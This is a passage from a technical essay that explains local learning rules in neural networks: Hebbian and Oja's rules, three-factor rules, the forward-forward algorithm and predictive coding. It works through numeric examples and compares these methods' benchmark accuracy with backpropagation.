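where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is the learning rate.

### Why the plain rule grows without limit

Suppose a neuron receives two numbers about a piece of fruit. The brightness b is 3 in sunlight and −3 in shade, and the colour c is 1 for red and −1 for green. All four combinations are equally common. The neuron has a weight p for brightness and a weight q for colour, and no nonlinear function, so

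y = p · b + q · c

Both inputs average zero, so their variances are the averages of their squares, which are 9 for brightness and 1 for colour. Hebb's rule changes p by 9ηp and q by ηq on average over the four combinations, so each weight grows in proportion to its own size. If η is 0.01 and both weights start at 0.1, then after 100 average steps p is about 553 and q about 0.27. A stronger weight makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the weight further, and nothing limits this growth.

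Hebb's rule has a local objective. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule amounts to gradient descent on minus half the neuron's squared output. This quantity has no lower bound, so the weights never converge.

### Oja's correction

In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that makes each weight decay faster when the output is large:

Δw = η · (x · y − y² · w)

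Baldi and Sadowski note that this term follows, to a first approximation, from requiring the list of weights to keep a constant length.

Let V be the average of y², which here is 9p² + q². The average changes are now

- for p: η(9 − V)p
- for q: η(1 − V)q

Unless both weights are zero, both changes are zero only if p is ±1 and q is 0, or if p is 0 and q is ±1. The second solution is unstable. V is 1 there, so any small nonzero p grows at a rate of 8η. At the first solution V is 9, so any small q shrinks at the same rate, and the neuron ends up responding only to brightness.

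The same reasoning works for any number of inputs, even correlated ones. The *principal components* of a set of inputs are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. The part of the weight list that lies along a direction with variance λ changes at the rate η(λ − V). Since V is the same for every direction, the part with the largest λ outgrows the rest. V rises until it equals that λ, at which point the list has length 1. Oja's neuron therefore learns the first principal component, as long as it starts with some weight in that direction.

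### A neuron that nothing corrects

Now suppose the task is to report colour, so that y should equal c. The neuron needs p = 0 and q = 1. With the loss L defined as half the average squared error,

L = ½ · (9p² + (q − 1)²)

At Oja's solution of p = 1 and q = 0, the loss is 5 and its gradient g is 9 for p and −1 for q. Gradient descent would lower p and raise q until the loss reached zero. Oja's average update u is zero for both weights even though g is not, so this is slack in the unpressed sense. More repetitions can't reduce the loss, because Oja's rule doesn't depend on it.

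Oja's rule moves the weights away from the right answer even when they start near it. From p = 0.1 and q = 1, where the loss is only 0.045, it brings p close to 1 and q close to 0.1 in fewer than 60 average steps at η = 0.01. If the two inputs varied equally, the weights would keep their initial ratio.

This neuron is the output neuron, so its slack is not due to distance from the error. In practice, Hebbian layers usually feed a final classifier that learns from labels. Suppose the classifier here is a single weight that multiplies y. That weight would fall to zero, since brightness carries no information about colour. The gradients for p and q would then fall to zero too, and by the previous section's definitions the neuron would be trapped instead of unpressed.

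### Competition between neurons

A second Oja neuron with the same inputs would also learn brightness. Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, identify this convergence of all units on the same dominant input direction as the main way a system without an error signal fails. They counter it with an *anti-Hebbian* rule, which makes neurons that are active together inhibit each other. In the fruit example, this would push the second neuron towards colour, and a later layer could read the answer from that neuron. Removing the anti-Hebbian rule from their image-recognition system lowered its accuracy from 80.1% to 74.6%, the largest drop from removing any single component.

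Competition can also decide which neurons learn. In a *winner-take-all* layer, only the neuron with the strongest response changes its weights, which move towards the current input. Different neurons come to specialize in different kinds of input. A *soft* winner-take-all layer gives every neuron a share of the learning according to its response. With a common formula for the shares, called softmax, responses of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each neuron then follows

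Δw = η · share · (x − response · w)

*SoftHebb* (2021) proves that a network of this kind builds a probabilistic model of its inputs. Under certain assumptions, the network also minimizes a standard classification loss without seeing any labels. The fruit example shows that this does not hold in general, because if the inputs vary mostly with the light, a model of them will mostly describe the light.

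### Spike timing

Hebb wrote of one cell helping to fire another, which requires the first cell to fire before the second. The product x · y does not depend on this order, but *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP) does. In the usual version, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weaker if it fires shortly after. The size of the change falls exponentially with the time between the two spikes. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the maximum change and a gap of 60 milliseconds produces 5%.

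STDP still uses no information about the task. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both STDP and Hebb's rule for being unable to use supervised signals or coordinate weights across layers.

### Adding a third factor

A *three-factor rule* multiplies the Hebbian change by a signal M that the whole network receives:

Δw = η · M · x · y

Dopamine is one candidate for M in the brain. In *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that it can determine whether a synapse changes and can turn weakening into strengthening.

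A simple reward only partly repairs the fruit neuron. The reward M is 1 when the sign of y matches the colour and −1 when it doesn't. At p = 1 and q = 0 the neuron is right half the time, so the rewards and penalties cancel in the average change to p, which is now zero, while q rises by 3η. This moves the neuron towards colour, but as q grows, p starts growing again and the two weights approach equality. The neuron is right every time only if q is more than three times p, because the brightness signal is three times as large as the colour signal. It therefore stays right only half the time. Even a neuron that was always right would not stay that way, because M would always be 1 and the rule would become Hebb's again.

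Trial and error works better. Suppose the neuron adds a tiny random amount ξ, either +s or −s, to its output, and M reports how much the loss changed as a result. The weight then changes by

Δw = −η · M · ξ · x / s²

If the error is e = y − c, the loss changes by about ξ · e. Since ξ² = s², the weight change is −η · e · x, the same as in backpropagation, so the neuron's output comes to indicate colour. Lv and colleagues treat this method, *perturbation learning*, as a separate family, and object that it needs distinct phases with and without the random change.

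### Why the broadcast signal gets noisier

The calculation was exact because only one neuron varied. If N neurons vary at once, M is the sum of all their effects. Each neuron's estimate of its own error then includes the errors of the other N − 1, each with a random sign. If every neuron matters equally, the noise is typically √(N − 1) times as large as the signal, which is 10 times for 101 neurons and 100 times for 10,001.

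Averaging over about N − 1 trials reduces the noise to the size of the signal. A network of 10,001 neurons therefore needs about 10,000 trials to get a rough version of what backpropagation calculates in one.

The updates still follow the gradient on average, so this rule puts every weight under optimization pressure. It has to take small steps to limit the noise, which slows learning throughout the network. Unlike the relay that orthonormal described, the broadcast doesn't weaken with distance. A brain that relied on this rule would be slow to correct rare errors, even in neurons next to the output, because those errors provide few trials to average.

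A single number can be enough as a global training signal if each layer has a simpler task. In *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained five layers to have low activity when an image and its label matched and high activity when they did not. The only global signal was whether the two matched. The network classified 95% of handwritten digits correctly. Under certain conditions, the method is equivalent to a three-factor Hebbian rule.

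### How well deep Hebbian networks do

In an early test, Baldi and Sadowski trained networks on all 256 functions that map three binary inputs to one binary output. A single layer learned 104 of them, and adding a lower layer that learned without targets let the network learn all 256. Networks stacked this way still fail on complex functions.

For a long time, adding Hebbian layers did little to improve image recognition. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) found that networks using the older winner-take-all rules did worse than networks with untrained random weights. They instead used the soft version of winner-take-all and reversed the sign of the update for every neuron except the most active one. Their networks had convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They trained these layers one at a time,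 passing the unlabelled images through each layer once before freezing it. Each layer had four times as many neurons as the one before, and the network ended with a classifier trained on labels.

On CIFAR-10, this network classified 80.3% of images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the same network trained by backpropagation. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it classified 27.3% correctly, about twice the untrained network's 14.0%.

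Deng and colleagues trained each block of a network to preserve which images resemble each other, a goal derived from Oja's rule. Gradients still flow within each block, but not between blocks. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) assigns every neuron in every layer to a category before training starts, which largely avoids the credit assignment problem. After a wrong or narrowly correct answer, neurons assigned to the correct category strengthen their Hebbian connections, and those assigned to the strongest wrong category weaken theirs.

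Hua and colleagues let a Hebbian rule set the size of each weight change and used backpropagation to set its sign.

| Work | Signals that guide the layers before the output | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Backpropagation in the same or a similar-sized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journé and colleagues | Activities only | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Gradients of a label-free goal within each block | 81.1% | – |
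| Fatan Serj and colleagues | Activities only | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| Loverich | Activities, with signs based on the label | 80.7% | – |
| Hua and colleagues | Activities, with signs from backpropagation | 86.4% | 87.0% |

Without backpropagated signs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely changed since 2022. Part of that accuracy comes from the design of the network. Fatan Serj and colleagues' system, which has hand-designed filters, scored 61.4% before any of its Hebbian weights were trained.

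The signs matter far more on ImageNet. In one network that Hua and colleagues used to compare methods, Journé and colleagues' rule reached 26.1% accuracy, Hua and colleagues' method 53.7% and backpropagation 58.8%. In ResNet-50, a deeper standard network, Hua and colleagues' method reached 73.1% and backpropagation 76.0%. They present the sign as a stand-in for dopamine, but dopamine is broadcast and can't give each of millions of weights a separate instruction, as the sign does. The Hebbian part also contributes. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 63.2% when they used the signs alone.

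Accuracy has also improved on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. Deng and colleagues reached 40.3%, compared with 34.1% for the 2022 method in their network. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reports 42.3% for a local Hebbian rule in a network with bottom-up and top-down paths, compared with 35.6% and 37.1% for two ordinary convolutional networks.

Depth remains a problem. Deng and colleagues found that their gains shrank slightly as they added layers, and suggested that noise builds up because purely local learning has too little context to remove it. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) reports a similar pattern with combined sound and video. Deeper networks generally did worse under the biologically constrained rules, although on one dataset a shallow Hebbian network scored 60.6%,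 close to backpropagation's 61.9%.

### Are the features reusable?

Defenders of Hebbian learning reply that accuracy on one task is the wrong test. Journé and colleagues argue that a global loss specializes features to its task, while features learned from the statistics of the input stay generic. Structure that is slack for one task may be useful for another, as with the brightness neuron, which is useless for judging colour but would be ideal for judging the weather.

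Some evidence supports this. Deng and colleagues trained their Hebbian layers on Tiny ImageNet and only the final classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 80.0%, about one point lower than when they trained everything on CIFAR-10. In the reverse transfer, accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Generic features also help when labels are scarce. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, Journé and colleagues' network scored 76.2%, compared with 74.5% for the same network trained by backpropagation on the labelled images alone.

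But Hebbian features are not always so general. Deng and colleagues noticed that the 2022 method tended to discard colour, which would make it worse at sorting fruit. Their transfer tests also compared Hebbian features only with each other, so they don't show that features learned by backpropagation would have transferred worse.

Backpropagation doesn't need labels either. Journé and colleagues' comparison includes SimCLR, which uses backpropagation to train a network to recognize altered versions of the same image. SimCLR reached 76.5% on ImageNet in a much larger network with long training, and 30.0% in a smaller one with a tenth as many passes through the data. If unlabelled data produces more reusable features, that may be a reason to change the loss and keep backpropagation.

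## The forward-forward algorithm and other layer-by-layer objectives

Plain Hebbian layers learn without any information about the task. The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022, includes labels in the training data and gives each layer its own objective. Al Mubasher and Awad report that Hinton shared the doubts about whether the cortex could run backpropagation's backward pass, which his algorithm replaces with a second forward pass.

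### Real and false inputs

For labelled images, the training program writes a label into each image. A positive input is an image with its true label, and a negative input is an image with a wrong one. Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive inputs and weakly to negative ones. The strength of the response is the layer's *goodness*, the sum of its neurons' squared activities:

g = y1² + y2² + …

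The layer's estimate of the probability that an input is positive is p = σ(g − θ). Here θ is a threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For one positive and one negative input, the layer's loss is

−ln σ(g⁺ − θ) − ln σ(θ − g⁻)

The first term is small when the positive input's goodness is well above the threshold, and the second is small when the negative input's goodness is well below it.

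In a small example, a layer of two neurons receives the colour of a red fruit, c = 1, and a label t, which is 1 for "red" and −1 for "green". Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first neuron has weights of 1 for colour and 0.5 for the label, and the second has 0.5 and −0.5. The threshold is 2 because *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), following Hinton's code, sets it to the number of neurons in the layer.

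| Label | First neuron | Second neuron | Goodness | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" (true) | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| "Green" (false) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.32 |

The loss is −ln 0.56 − ln 0.68, or about 0.96. Gradient descent reduces it by changing each weight in proportion to (1 − p) · x · y for the positive input and −p · x · y for the negative one, where x is the signal the weight carries and y is its neuron's activity. This is Hebb's rule for the positive input and its reverse for the negative one, scaled by a factor that is the same for every weight in the layer. A step of one tenth of the gradient raises the positive input's goodness to 3.11 and lowers the negative input's to 0.95, which reduces the loss to 0.59.

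To classify a new image, the program runs it through the network once with each possible label, adds up the goodness across layers for each run, and chooses the label with the highest total. Researchers also often train a separate classifier on the layers' activities, without letting its errors change those layers.

### Why layers normalize their output

Goodness is the squared length of the list of activities. If the next layer received the activities unchanged, it could meet its own objective by copying that length, without learning anything new. Each layer therefore rescales its output to a fixed length before passing it on. In the example, (1.5, 0) becomes (1.41, 0) and (0.5, 1) becomes (0.63, 1.26). The squares now sum to 2 in both cases, so the next layer can distinguish the inputs only by their pattern of activity.

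The choice of rescaling matters in deep networks. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, prove that scaling each layer's list of activations to length 1 makes goodness in deep layers collapse as the layers get wider. *The Trifecta* (2023) describes a trade-off between making layers learn new features and letting them reuse old ones. It found that features quickly became less useful with depth under one common kind of normalization, and stayed most useful without normalization.

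A layer can also lower some versions of its loss without getting any better at separating real inputs from false ones. One such loss, ln(1 + e^−(g⁺ − g⁻)), depends only on the difference between the two goodnesses. Doubling every weight in the fruit layer multiplies both goodnesses by four. This raises the difference from 1 to 4 and lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.02, but the pattern of activity stays the same, and rescaling removes the extra length.

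Giannitrapani and Frezza found that this inflation reached a factor of 133 in training. They replaced goodness with a version that ignores overall scale, which closed 16% to 61% of the gap to backpropagation. Hinton's fixed threshold also limited the inflation, to a factor of 1.4, but accuracy was no better than with the variant, so limiting the inflation was evidently not enough to make the layers learn better features.

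### Other goals for a layer

Other methods also stop gradients from crossing between layers but give each layer a different goal from forward-forward's. *Greedy layer-wise training* attaches a temporary classifier to the first layer, trains the two together to predict the label, freezes the layer and moves on to the next. *Local classifiers* train all layers at once, each with its own classifier. In both methods, a layer and its classifier must pick the right label from the whole set, whereas a forward-forward layer only has to tell true labels from false ones. AugLocal puts a small extra network between each layer and its classifier, and makes this network deeper for early layers than for late ones.

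Wu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks of three, six and nine layers.

| Method | What it gives up | Accuracy with 3 layers | With 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Locality | 79.3% | 86.1% |
| Forward-forward | Signals from later layers, and most detail about the classes | 48.0% | 54.1% |
| Greedy layer-wise | Any change to a layer once it is finished | 78.5% | 77.7% |
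| Local classifiers | Signals from later layers | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| AugLocal | Strict locality, since gradients cross several extra layers | 80.7% | 86.7% |

Local classifiers were more accurate than backpropagation in three-layer networks, but adding six more layers barely improved their accuracy. A layer trained to predict the label by itself may discard details that a later layer could have used. AugLocal's early layers learn features that several later layers can build on, and its accuracy rose with depth, as backpropagation's did.

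The forward-forward algorithm did far worse, but its results depend heavily on the setup. In another test by Wu and colleagues, which used a three-layer network, a threshold that changed during training and a cap on gradient size, it came within 2.3 points of backpropagation.

### Chasing a moving input

Wu and colleagues also looked for a mathematical explanation of the gap. They first studied a single layer with the rest of the network frozen. They proved that the squared size of the gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the layer's excess loss, meaning how far its loss is above the lowest value available nearby. The gradient therefore cannot be zero while any excess remains, and with a suitable step size, every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess.

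The proof assumes that activities stay bounded, that goodness changes smoothly and that different training examples pull the weights in sufficiently different directions at the start. Very wide layers tend to meet the last condition. The weights must also stay near their starting values, and Wu and colleagues don't show that they do during long training that substantially changes a network's features.

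When all the layers learn at once, every change to the first layer alters the second layer's input, so the second layer has stepped towards the best weights for an input it will no longer receive. Suppose each step removes a tenth of the excess loss, but the changes below can add back as much as 0.01. The excess falls quickly to 0.1, where each step removes only 0.01, and may get no lower. The theorem for the whole network similarly limits the average excess to a part that shrinks with every step plus a constant.

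This is only an upper bound, so the real loss could still fall to its minimum. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the plateau comes from their method of proof. It may not be permanent, because the first layer's input never changes. If that layer converges, the second layer's input stops changing too, so the second layer can then converge, and so on through the network. The changing inputs would then cause a delay that grows with depth. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports that shallower layers may indeed improve sooner than deeper ones.

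Wu and colleagues' evidence for a real plateau comes from networks of 2 to 16 layers that learned to separate two clusters of points. The loss fell steadily for about 1,000 steps and then more slowly, and the level at which it slowed depended on depth. However, the step size shrank throughout the experiment. By step 1,000 it was about a twentieth of its initial value, which would have slowed progress even without a moving input.

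### Inputs that grow alike

Another theorem concerns the similarity between the patterns of activity that two inputs, such as a cat and a dog, produce at each layer. A similarity of 1 means the patterns are the same. Under certain conditions, the similarity for every pair of inputs approaches 1 exponentially with depth. For example, if the difference shrank by a tenth at each layer, 35% of it would be left after 10 layers and 0.5% after 50.

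The theorem makes strong assumptions. It treats each layer's weights as an independent random draw from the same distribution, which describes an untrained network better than a trained one. It also assumes that the patterns are already similar and that the layers shrink differences on average. The theorem doesn't involve the goodness loss, so any difference between learning rules has to come from whether training counteracts the collapse.

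If a cat and a dog produce almost the same activity at some layer, backpropagation can still push the two patterns apart. Their correct outputs differ, so the errors that return to the layer differ too. In a forward-forward layer, the push on the activities always points along the activity vector, and only its size and sign vary. Two inputs with nearly the same pattern therefore get pushes along nearly the same line.

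Wu and colleagues measure this variety by *effective rank*, roughly the number of different directions in which a layer's error signals point. Two equally strong directions give a value of 2, but the value falls to 1.02 if one has 99 times the variance of the other. Wu and colleagues prove that under backpropagation the effective rank at every layer is at least a fixed fraction of its value at the output. If that fraction is large enough, the total over all layers grows in proportion to depth. Where representations collapse, the forward-forward total stays below a fixed limit however many layers are added.

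The result for backpropagation assumes that errors return through nearly the same transformation for every input. Wu and colleagues checked this only in untrained networks with random inputs, where the largest deviation fell from 1.14 with 4 layers to 0.21 with 64. The guaranteed fraction is e^−8ρ, where ρ measures how strongly the layers transform their inputs, so it is less than 2% when ρ is 0.5.

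The measurements in trained networks are more persuasive than the guarantee. In networks of three, six and nine layers, the effective rank of the last layer's error signals stayed near 1 under forward-forward learning, most clearly in the deepest network. Under backpropagation, it was about 6 to 9.

### Letting gradients cross layers

In the most informative experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how local the learning was while keeping the network's forward computation the same. They divided 12 convolutional layers into blocks, each with its own goodness loss, and let gradients travel only within blocks.

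| Blocks | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average effective rank of error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation with the usual classification loss | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Letting gradients cross all 12 layers closed 26 points of the 33-point gap between strictly local learning and ordinary backpropagation. Blocked gradients can't explain the remaining 7 points, which may arise because telling true labels from false ones is a less effective training task than choosing among ten classes. Wu and colleagues add that larger blocks also meant fewer separate losses and optimizers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how far gradients travel.

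In a separate test of the importance of diversity, making each update equally strong in all its directions raised forward-forward accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7% in a three-layer network, but backpropagation was still 21 points ahead. A lack of diversity in the updates therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The gap was largest in language models. Wu and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. As models grew from 7 million to 124 million weights, perplexity fell from 138 to 28 with backpropagation, from 166 to 42 with local classifiers, and from 516 to 258 with forward-forward, which showed no improvement over the last doubling in size. The comparison makes local classifiers look better than they are, because their extra output weights brought the largest model to 587 million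 weights.

Depth had a less consistent effect than the theory might suggest. In single runs with residual networks of 18 to 108 layers, local classifiers and two similar methods matched backpropagation on handwritten digits. The best of these methods trailed it by 5 to 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 8 to 14 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes. But on CIFAR-100 the gap narrowed with depth, from 11.3 points to 7.8 with the stronger training recipe. Five forward-forward variants scored between 29% and 42% on CIFAR-10 at every depth, while backpropagation scored over 95%.

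### Better deep variants

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeeperForward*, trained much better forward-forward networks, with 17 layers, after changing the definition of goodness. When goodness is the sum of squared activities, a neuron whose output is zero gets no update, as happened to the second fruit neuron on the true label. A few very active neurons can also dominate the sum and leave most of the others inactive. Sun and colleagues used average activity instead, which still updates neurons whose output is zero. Their normalization subtracts this average so that it isn't passed to the next layer.

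They also divided each layer's channels (sets of neurons that share a filter) into one group per class. The layer's answer is the class whose group has the highest average activity, so the method needs only one pass per image and no false inputs. At the end, it keeps the consecutive layers whose combined answers work best on held-out images and discards any layers after them. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) argues that this grouping is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes because the number of channels must grow with the number of classes.

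*Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* reports that DeeperForward reached 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 88.7% with longer training and more heavily altered images. The paper's own variant reached 91.8%. To test how far this progress extends, the paper compared a version of its variant with a backpropagation network that had the same main layers and training recipe. The comparison included synthetic tasks with labels from a randomly generated "teacher" network.

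| Task | Forward-forward accuracy minus backpropagation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, 5 classes | −0.2 points |
| Synthetic, 50 classes | +2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | −2.4 points |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | −5.9 points |

More classes helped forward-forward learning on synthetic data and hurt it on photographs. The proposed explanation is that extra synthetic classes mainly add outputs, while extra classes of photographs also require finer distinctions. CIFAR-100 allows a partial test, because each image has one of 100 detailed labels and one of 20 broad ones. The gap was 11.4 points with the detailed labels and 8.0 with the broad ones. That fits the explanation, but the networks had not finished training in either comparison, and the gap with detailed labels later shrank by 5.4 points.

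On 100 ImageNet classes at full resolution, the variant reached only 49.4%. Layer-local learning can do better, since the comparison table in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* also lists a newer method that scored 73.0% with a different network. The paper interprets many of the improvements, such as adding labels to the input and combining the answers of several layers, as partial substitutes for the signals that backpropagation sends between layers.

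### Whether this is the slack in the argument

Early forward-forward layers keep structure that optimizing for the task would have changed. Suppose an early layer's goodness for a positive input is 7 above the threshold. The factor 1 − p that scales its update is about 0.001, however badly the later layers classify the image. If a small change to the early layer would have prevented the mistake, its weights contribute to the error but get almost no correction for it.

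But this slack comes from the mismatch between a layer's objective and the network's, whereas orthonormal proposed that errors fail to correct a pattern because they are rare and far away. A forward-forward layer gets the label with every example, and it can leave common errors uncorrected as easily as rare ones. Local rules that follow the global gradient, as equilibrium propagation can, would not produce this slack.

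The resulting structure also looks repetitive. In a seven-layer network trained with the variant from *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, the last three layers disagreed on only 3% to 6% of test images. *Layer Collaboration in the Forward-Forward Algorithm* attributes the algorithm's limits to independent training, which prevents layers from building complex features together. When Wu and colleagues compared the final layers' activity on 1,000 images, the forward-forward networks had less varied representations than the backpropagation networks at all three depths. Orthonormal's argument depends on distinct patterns that survive because learning doesn't change them, but forward-forward training reshapes every layer, and much of the structure it leaves is duplicated.

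An early layer might still hold information that the labels do not require, such as whether a fruit was in sunlight. Accuracy and effective rank would not show this, because neither measures what the activity represents. Hebbian layers, such as the one with the brightness neuron, are more likely to hold such information.

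## Predictive coding

Like forward-forward, predictive coding updates each weight using only local signals. But its layers all work to reduce the same quantity, so an error at the output can affect every layer, whereas a forward-forward layer can meet its own objective while the network's answer stays wrong. Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex. The original model learned from natural images without labels, and researchers later adapted it to learn from correct answers (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019).

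### Energy and settling

On the three-weight chain, the input has so far determined every activity, so h2 was always w2 · h1. In predictive coding, w2 · h1 is only a prediction of h2, and the actual activity can differ from it. The differences are called prediction errors:

- e1 = h1 − w1 · x
- e2 = h2 − w2 · h1
- e3 = y − w3 · h2

The *energy* is half the sum of their squares:

E = ½ · (e1² + e2² + e3²)

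When the network has only an input, the activities settle where every error is zero, and the output is the same as in an ordinary network. During training, the program also holds the output at the target. The errors then usually can't all be zero, so h1 and h2 shift until the energy is as low as it can be with the current weights. The weights change only after the activities settle, in the direction that lowers the energy further.

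Both phases use local signals. Since h1 appears in only two of the errors, it changes in proportion to −e1 + w2 · e2. The first term pulls h1 towards its own predicted value, and the second pulls it towards a value that would predict h2 better. The change in w2 is

Δw2 = η · e2 · h1

The weight update in predictive coding is a Hebbian product of the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) proposes that separate neurons represent the errors. Each error neuron receives excitation from the neuron it is paired with and inhibition from the neurons that predict that neuron's activity.

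Weight transport is still a problem because e2 must return to h1 multiplied by w2, which takes a second connection of the same strength. The rule changes both connections by the same amount, so they stay equal if they start equal. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) adds that unequal connections can also come to match if weights decay, because the initial difference fades.

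### The chain with its output at the target

The chain starts with h1 = 1, h2 = 0.5 and an output of 0.25. When the program moves the output to the target of −0.75, e3 becomes −1, while e1 and e2 are still zero. The table shows how the errors spread with a settling step size of 0.1.

| Settling steps | e1 | e2 | e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.975 |
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.093 | −0.953 |
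| 5 | −0.019 | −0.186 | −0.902 |
| 20 | −0.123 | −0.341 | −0.798 |
| Fully settled | −0.190 | −0.381 | −0.762 |

Once the activities stop changing, e2 equals w3 · e3 and e1 equals w2 · e2. The errors in backpropagation obey the same relation. But settling has also lowered h1 from 1 to 0.810 and h2 from 0.5 to 0.024, which affects the weight changes. Before multiplication by the learning rate, they are:

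| Weight | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | −0.190 | −0.25 |
| w2 | −0.308 | −0.5 |
| w3 | −0.018 | −0.5 |

Under predictive coding, the weight farthest from the error, w1, gets 37% of the total change, compared with 20% under backpropagation. The nearest weight, w3, barely changes because its input h2 is almost zero. The two methods' weight changes point about 39 degrees apart, so a small predictive-coding step still lowers the loss.

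This uneven split also frees the chain from the trap described earlier, in which w2 and w3 stayed equal. Predictive coding lowers w2 much faster than w3, so with small steps w2 soon passes through zero, and the error then disappears. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) cites earlier work showing that in linear networks, settling also makes many saddle points flatter than this one easy to escape.

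However, the correction takes time to reach w1. After one settling step, e1 is still zero, so w1 would not change if learning happened then. If learning happened after five steps, w1 would get about a tenth of its final correction.

This resembles the row of neurons that illustrated orthonormal's argument. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model of settling in which each error moves a fraction of the way towards the next one, as the neurons in that row did. But in predictive coding, all these steps happen during a single example, whereas in the row the error had to occur again for each step.

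A rule that uses only neighbouring signals can therefore correct a distant weight the first time an error occurs, as long as the activities have time to settle. That learning is local (premise 1) does not by itself imply that rare errors never correct patterns far upstream (premise 2). For that to be true, settling in the brain must also stop too early, or the error must get lost on the way.

### When the updates match backpropagation

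Whittington and Bogacz's 2017 paper identifies three conditions under which predictive coding agrees with backpropagation:

- **The network's answer is already right.** Neither method then changes the weights.
- **The answer is nearly right.** The activities hardly move during settling, so the weight changes are nearly proportional to backpropagation's.
- **The target has only a weak influence on the network.** The full model divides each prediction error by a variance, and a large variance at the output weakens the signal that disturbs the other layers.

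On the chain, an output variance of 100 makes the weight changes much smaller. Multiplying the learning rate by 100 compensates and gives −0.249, −0.497 and −0.492, close to backpropagation's values.

Whittington and Bogacz tested output variances of 1 and 100 on handwritten digits, in networks with two hidden layers of 600 neurons. By the end of training, both versions, like backpropagation, made no errors on the training images and misclassified 1.7% to 1.8% of held-out images. Matching backpropagation closely made no difference to accuracy on this easy task.

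Careful timing can make the match exact. Suppose settling steps are size 1 instead of 0.1, and each weight changes when its error first becomes nonzero. At the start, w3 changes by −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. One step later, e2 is −0.5 and h1 is still 1, so w2 changes by −0.5. After another step, e1 is −0.25, and w1 changes by −0.25. Song and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for networks that settle for only the first few steps. Innocenti and colleagues consider timing this precise biologically implausible.

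For linear networks that settle fully, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, use an exact formula. The settled energy equals the loss divided by a factor s, which on the chain is

s = 1 + w3² + (w3 · w2)² = 1.3125

The loss of 0.5 therefore becomes an energy of 0.381. Predictive coding follows the gradient of this ratio, which can fall because the loss falls or because s rises. Raising s requires a larger w2 or w3, which works against the decrease that backpropagation would make, so w3 barely changed.

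If the error is large enough, the pull towards a higher s can dominate. With a target of −2.75, a step size of 0.1 raises w3 from 0.5 to 0.71, whereas backpropagation would lower it to 0.35. The loss rises from 4.5 to 4.66 and keeps rising for two more steps before falling. During those steps, the weights are unpressed as a group, because their combined change raises the loss.

With suitable scaling of the weights, s approaches 1 in networks much wider than they are deep. Innocenti and colleagues (2026) prove that in linear networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, the relative difference between the two gradients then shrinks at least as fast as depth divided by width. Experiments also showed close agreement in wide convolutional networks and transformers. Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the brain, which is also much wider than deep, could approximate backpropagation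 this way.

### Settling before learning

Song and colleagues argue that the departure from backpropagation is an advantage. They call it *prospective configuration* because the activities first move towards the pattern the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. An ear injury stops it hearing the water, but it still smells the salmon. Suppose the sight of the river activates one neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, with all three weights equal to 1. Backpropagation lowers the sight weight and the sound weight equally. Since the smell prediction also depends on the sight weight, the bear's expectation of smelling salmon falls half as much as its expectation of hearing water.

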